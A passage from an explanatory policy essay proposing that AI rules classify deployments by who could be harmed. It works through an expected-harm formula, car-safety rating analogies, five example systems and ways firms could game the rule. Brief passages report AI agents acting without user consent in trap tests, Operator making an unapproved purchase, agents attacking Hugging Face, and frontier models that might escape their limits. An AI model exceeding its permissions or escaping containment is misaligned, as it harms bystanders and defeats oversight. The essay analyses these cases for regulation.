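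None of the databases records how often people use each kind of system without incident. Ten reports would be more alarming for a system with a thousand users than for one with a hundred million. Regulators can use incident data to identify which groups to ask about, but not to estimate how likely a particular system is to harm those groups.

### Classify the deployment, and do it again

The best reply to these difficulties is to classify each deployment instead of the model. The medical chatbot, the loan screen and the meeting summaries that use Meta's model would each have their own exposure class, and the operator would describe who could be exposed before switching the system on. The OECD's results support this, since assessors agreed more when they knew how a system would be used. Developers would still need duties for dangers that the model poses wherever it runs.

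The operator would then have to reclassify the system when its permissions change. Checking every new setting would be unworkable, so a law could name a few changes that trigger a review: the agent can contact people outside the company, spend or demand money, report information about someone to another organisation, or run code on outside computers. The letting agency could add an email template without a review but would need one before letting the agent search for addresses. Drone rules similarly change a pilot's duties when uninvolved people appear below the drone.

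Part of this would be easier to enforce for software than for a drone. An agent platform could withhold the new permission until the operator completed the review, and keep a record for inspectors. The agency would still have reason to describe its system as harmless, so the developer or an outside assessor would have to check the riskier classes. For agents capable of escaping their limits, the review would also need to cover whom they could reach if they did, which again requires testing the model's abilities.

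This solution works less well for a chatbot open to everyone. ChatGPT is in a sense a single deployment, and its users include schoolchildren, novelists and a few people planning murder. A chatbot can also contribute to violence against a third party without any special permissions, if the user carries out the violence himself. A regulator could require the operator to plan for harm to both users and the people around them, but the operator could not have identified Suzanne Adams as a potential victim at launch.

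For such systems, a change in what the operator knows is equivalent to a change in permissions. When OpenAI flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account, it in effect reclassified her from an ordinary user to a possible danger to others. This achieved little because she could open a second account. According to Newsday, one of the victims' suits, brought on behalf of the injured student Maya Gebala, seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to keep such users off ChatGPT. That would be hard to enforce without checking identities, which would reduce every other user's privacy.

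### A test with independent coders

Researchers could test how well exposure classification works by having several reviewers classify the same systems independently. They might take 400 new deployments, including many that use the same few models, and give each reviewer only the information a regulator would have at launch. The reviewers would list the groups each system could harm and say whether those people know of the risk, have agreed to it and can avoid it. They would repeat this whenever an operator expanded an agent's permissions.

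The researchers would need to correct for chance agreement. If two coders each said that 80% of systems endanger bystanders, they would agree on 68% of systems even if they guessed at random. Actual agreement on 80% would be only three eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Coders could also agree completely by marking every system as dangerous to everyone, which would not help a regulator.

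Comparing the classifications with what happens over the next two or three years is harder. News reports would be a poor measure, so participating operators would have to log complaints, wrong recipients and near misses, and the researchers would survey people outside the companies who might not know whom to complain to. Assessors who hadn't seen the original classifications would then decide who had been harmed.

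A fair comparison would place the same number of systems under strict duties whether they were ranked by exposure, capability or purpose. Suppose 40 of the 400 deployments later harm bystanders. If the 100 that the exposure coders rated most dangerous include 32 of those 40, the 100 with the most capable models include 15, and the 100 with the most sensitive purposes include 20, then exposure would be the best guide to bystander harm. If all three did about equally well, lawmakers would have little reason to add exposure to the classifications they already use.

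Catastrophes are too rare for such a study to test, so the results would apply mainly to everyday harms like wrong demands and unfair refusals. A quicker version could use launch documents for older systems, including some that later caused incidents and similar ones that didn't. But the coders might recognise the famous failures, and anyone who had read about Tumbler Ridge could easily say that a chatbot can endanger a school without working it out from the documents.

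## A worked example: five AI systems under three kinds of rule

An exposure rule is easier to judge when applied to particular products. The one in this section is an illustration that no legislature has proposed, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, so a real legislature would also have to choose its own figures.

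### An illustrative rule

| Tier | Who could be harmed | Duties | Higher step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator tier | Only the operator, who knows the risks | The developer discloses test results and known failures | None |
| User tier | Individual users | Testing before launch; safe default settings | If children are likely to use it: separate tests and stricter defaults |
| Bystander tier | Anyone else, if the expected harm exceeds $10,000 a year | Minimum permissions; notice to victims within 14 days; $1 million of liability insurance | If one failure could hurt 100 people: outside testing and $50 million of insurance |

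A system belongs to every tier whose people it can harm, and the duties of all those tiers apply. The tiers don't rank victims. The step for children applies if they are likely to use the system, so an operator can't avoid it by not asking users' ages.

"Minimum permissions" means an agent can do only what its job requires. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a draft European cybersecurity standard, in which an email agent needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

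A notice must tell the victim what happened, who is responsible and how to complain, because she may otherwise never find out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-checking agent that sends another company's service millions of queries an hour and slows it down for its other users. The company running the service can see the traffic but not whose account is behind it.

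### Estimating the harm to bystanders

The $10,000 threshold requires an estimate of yearly harm:

*Expected harm = tasks × error rate × share of errors reaching bystanders × people reached per error × loss per person*

Suppose a company runs payment agents for many letting agencies, and the agents carry out 10 million tasks a year. At one error per 100,000 tasks, they make 100 errors a year. If 20% of those errors each cost one bystander $2,000, the expected harm is 20 × $2,000 = $40,000 a year, so the agents belong in the bystander tier. If each of those 20 errors reached 500 people, perhaps because an agent used the wrong mailing list, the expected harm would be $20 million.

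The company could reduce this harm without improving the model, for example by limiting each agent to ten messages an hour. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make the same point with a similar formula. They multiply the chance of failure by the value at risk, by how much the system is allowed to change without a human, and by how many more steps follow before somebody notices. They call this a conceptual model, not a measured law, and note that an organisation can choose two of the four factors.

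The error rate is much harder to find. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with email and spending access in a simulated world of shops, landlords and friends. Some tasks contained traps. In one, the user said "see what Dana thinks" about a draft he hadn't approved for sending. With only basic instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 did something its user had not agreed to in 43 of 174 trap runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 of 169. The researchers read the flagged runs and counted 15 clear harms for Claude and 27 for GPT.

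The researchers built the traps to provoke mistakes, and most office tasks contain none, so these error rates don't apply to everyday work, even though a rate of 25% in the formula would turn $40,000 into $1 billion. The researchers also sell one of the other assistants they tested. They counted violations from the user's side, so an unfair threat to a stranger could go uncounted if the user had approved it. A regulator would need error rates from ordinary work that also count harm to people other than the user.

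### Why an average hides disasters

Suppose that 99 out of every 100 errors that reach bystanders affect one person, and the other, a mass error, affects 500. With 20 such errors a year, a mass error happens about once in five years. In most years the harm is about $40,000, but a mass error adds $1 million. The long-run average is about $240,000 a year, and mass errors account for more than four fifths of it. A company that bases its estimate on last year's complaints will usually leave out mass errors.

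Even a correct average can mislead. A 1 in 25,000 chance each year of a $1 billion disaster adds $40,000 to the expected harm, the same as 20 wrong payment demands. But a $1 million insurance policy would compensate everyone who received a demand and hardly anyone hurt in the disaster. So the higher step depends on how many people one failure could hurt, much as launch rules have a separate test for rare failures over populated areas.

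Ignoring probability altogether would go too far, since almost any agent with an email account could in theory write to 100 people. Car engineers have a compromise in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. They rate each dangerous event on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains:

- Severity runs from 0, for no injuries, to 3, for life-threatening or fatal ones.
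- Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It has nothing to do with which group is at risk.
- Controllability runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the event is difficult or impossible to control.

The ratings determine a class from A to D, with D the strictest. Events below A need only ordinary quality management. According to the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, an event with a zero on any scale drops out of the process. For all other events, the grid matches the sum of the three ratings: 10 is class D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is below A.

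A steering failure scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 if it could kill someone, happens in a common driving situation and leaves little chance of recovery. If the situation is very rare, the score is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which still requires special safety work, so rarity alone doesn't exempt such a failure. But the severity scale stops at a fatal injury, so a failure that could kill 50 people scores no higher than one that could kill one. An AI rule would need another scale for the number of people affected.

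It would also have to settle who must be able to control the danger. Electronic Design says that controllability means control by the driver. CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), which cites the 2018 version of the standard, includes timely reactions by passengers and people near the vehicle. Suppose a wrong payment demand rates 2 for severity and 4 for exposure. The agency can easily prevent it by checking the message, so controllability is 1, the total is 7 and the class is A. The woman who receives the demand can do very little, so from her position controllability is 3, the total is 9 and the class is C.

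The agency's position also depends on whether anyone there is paying attention. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues distinguish attentive from inattentive drivers in partly self-driving cars, because a driver who isn't watching can't take over at once. An employee who approves demands without reading them is no better able to intervene.

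These ratings need judgment. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (2012), Van Eikema Hommes suggested using severity alone, partly because estimates of exposure can be subjective. Companies can't yet leave these ratings to AI. In *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested nine AI models on cases from real car projects, and none chose the right class more than 53% of the time. Human reviewers had agreed on about 90% of their ratings before discussing them. Asking the models to reason step by step made one dangerous mistake more common. The models put 41% of class A to C events below class A, up from 15%.

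### Five systems compared

In the table, the capability column assumes a compute threshold like California's, and the application column follows the EU AI Act.

| System | Capability tier | Application tier | Exposure tier (illustrative rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Nothing extra, unless it runs on a frontier model | Must tell people that it is an AI system | User tier, higher step for children; perhaps bystander tier |
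| Job-application screener | Usually nothing | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Bystander tier, higher step |
| Image-editing app | Usually nothing | Must mark its output; banned if it makes sexual images of real people without their consent | Bystander tier, perhaps higher step |
| Office agent with email and payment access | Nothing extra, unless it runs on a frontier model | Transparency duties only, unless it scores credit | Bystander tier; higher step if it can send in bulk |
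| Unreleased frontier model under test | Heaviest duties, if the law covers testing | Nothing, as it has no set purpose yet | Bystander tier, higher step, unless outside testers show that it can't get out |

When a capability tier applies to the chatbot or the office agent, it binds the model's developer, not the business that uses it. The exposure tier and the application tier differ least on the job screener and most on the office agent.

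**The companion chatbot.** The EU's AI Act requires little more than a label for chatbots it doesn't ban. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists chatbots among the systems that mainly have to tell people they are AI, while the Act prohibits systems that manipulate vulnerable people. A chatbot that encourages a child to depend on it, but doesn't clearly manipulate the child, needs only the label. Under the exposure rule, its operator would also have to test how it responds to children in distress and give them safer settings.

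It is less clear whether the chatbot also belongs in the bystander tier. Suppose it has 200,000 users, and a user's violence does $5 million of harm. If the chatbot leads one user in 10 million to such violence each year, the expected harm is $100,000. If it leads one in a billion, the expected harm is $1,000, well below the threshold. Nobody has measured this rate, so we can't use the formula to decide whether the chatbot belongs in that tier.

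**The job-application screener.** An agent that ranks CVs is high-risk under the EU's list however its maker describes the technology, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The exposure rule also gives it heavy duties, because one flaw can affect thousands of applicants. The application tier has the better test for this system, because a bias test would reveal discrimination that a sum of losses could miss. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects 1,000 people, each of whom had a 5% chance of a job worth $10,000 more than their next best option. The formula gives a loss of $500,000. But other applicants get those jobs, so the net loss could be close to zero even if all 1,000 were women over 50.

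The exposure rule would add notices and insurance, and it could also cover older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the EU's high-risk duties will generally not apply to a screener on the market before 2 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date.

**The image-editing app.** The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Orrick, it also covers general-purpose image tools if such images are foreseeable and the tool lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Earlier in the year, users of the chatbot Grok had made thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes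 effect* (2026). The article also reports that 81 members of the European Parliament think Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

For sexual images, the ban is stronger than anything in the exposure rule, but the exposure rule goes further for other fakes. If someone fakes a picture of a neighbour stealing a parcel, the app's maker must mark it as AI-generated in a form that software can read, but that won't help the neighbour much when people see the picture in a group chat. Here the formula's "error rate" would have to include outputs that were exactly what the user wanted. The notice duty also works badly, because the app can't identify the person in the picture without running face recognition on strangers. A complaints page and a duty to block repeated misuse would be more useful.

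AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, wanted the ban to apply only to tools whose makers neither add adequate safeguards nor act against misuse. It warned that a broader ban could harm open-source developers who take proper precautions. An exposure rule should have a similar limit, since people can use almost any photo editor to make somebody look bad.

**The office agent.** Most businesses could give an agent access to email and a bank account without taking on any high-risk duties under the EU's law. The exposure rule would require them to limit what the agent can send and spend, warn the people it harms and insure against their losses. Listing the people it could affect would not add much work. Nannini and colleagues already advise companies that build agents to record every outside action their agents can take, every connected system and every affected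 group of people, because several EU laws depend on these facts.

Permissions need to be enforced outside the model. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs in February 2025, although OpenAI had added safeguards to make it ask before buying anything. A payment limit at the bank would apply even if the agent ignored its instructions. The insurance requirement, however, amounts to a ban on a four-person letting agency's AI agent if no insurer will cover the agency, so lawmakers might have to let the developer insure all its customers together.

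**The unreleased frontier model.** A rule based on application can't assign a tier to a model that has no purpose yet. The developer would probably argue for the operator tier, as OpenAI could have done before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The illustrative rule presumes that the operator tier doesn't apply until outside testers show that the model can't escape, so in practice capability triggers the duty. An exposure rule also requires the developer to notify any company the model attacks and to carry insurance that pays for the damage. The formula doesn't help because nobody knows how often such a model would escape.

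### How companies could game the rule

The easiest way out of the bystander tier is to turn bystanders into users. The letting agency could add a link to each payment demand, stating that anyone who opens it accepts the agency's terms of use. When the woman with the wrong surname opens the link to find out why she owes $900, she formally becomes a user. An employer could do the same to job applicants with a tick box. Users can also become operators if a consumer app's terms say that each customer "deploys" the system at their own risk.

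To prevent this, a law could define a user as someone who chose the system for their own purposes, gives it instructions and can stop using it without losing a job, a home or money. Anyone the system contacts or assesses would remain a bystander, whatever they had signed, so Laura Mack, who exchanged emails with her landlord's agent, would be a bystander. Operators would have to be businesses with access to the test results.

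The EU's ban on sexual images is a good model for rules on consent. Jarovsky quotes its requirement that the depicted person's consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The person editing the picture can't give that consent on the depicted person's behalf by ticking a box. An exposure law could accept consent only from the person at risk, and only for the particular risk.

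The definition of exposure also matters, and a law should base it on whom the system can reach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* measured a group's exposure by its contact with AI systems and its dependence on them. If a statute used that definition, the agency could argue that the woman was barely exposed because she had never dealt with the agent before the demand arrived.

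A developer could also write "not for contacting the public" in its terms and then sell agents with unrestricted email accounts. Nannini and colleagues advise developers who want to exclude sensitive uses of their general-purpose agents to do so by both contract and technical means. The exposure rule should count only the technical limits. The developer would still have to plan for foreseeable misuse, as the EU's law already requires for high-risk systems.

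A company could also evade a size threshold by splitting itself up. The payment-agent company, with $40,000 of expected harm, could divide its customers among five subsidiaries with $8,000 each, all below the $10,000 threshold. The law should therefore add up the expected harm from all copies of a system run by companies under common control.

The agency might also claim that an employee approves every message. If she approves 2,000 in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. Approval can become a habit even with fewer messages. In Olieslagers and colleagues' tests, the assistant with the most safeguards asked its user 0.42 questions per run on tasks where the right answer was always yes. Inspectors could slip known errors into the queue and give the agency credit only for the share the employee catches.

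Finally, a company could report a low error rate by counting only the mistakes that people complain about. An outside auditor could check a random sample of tasks, but confirming a low rate takes a large sample. If the auditor finds no errors in 10,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 30 times the rate in the example and would mean $1.2 million of expected harm instead of $40,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without an error. The auditor would find mistakes much sooner by concentrating on risky cases, such as demands sent to people who share a surname with a tenant.
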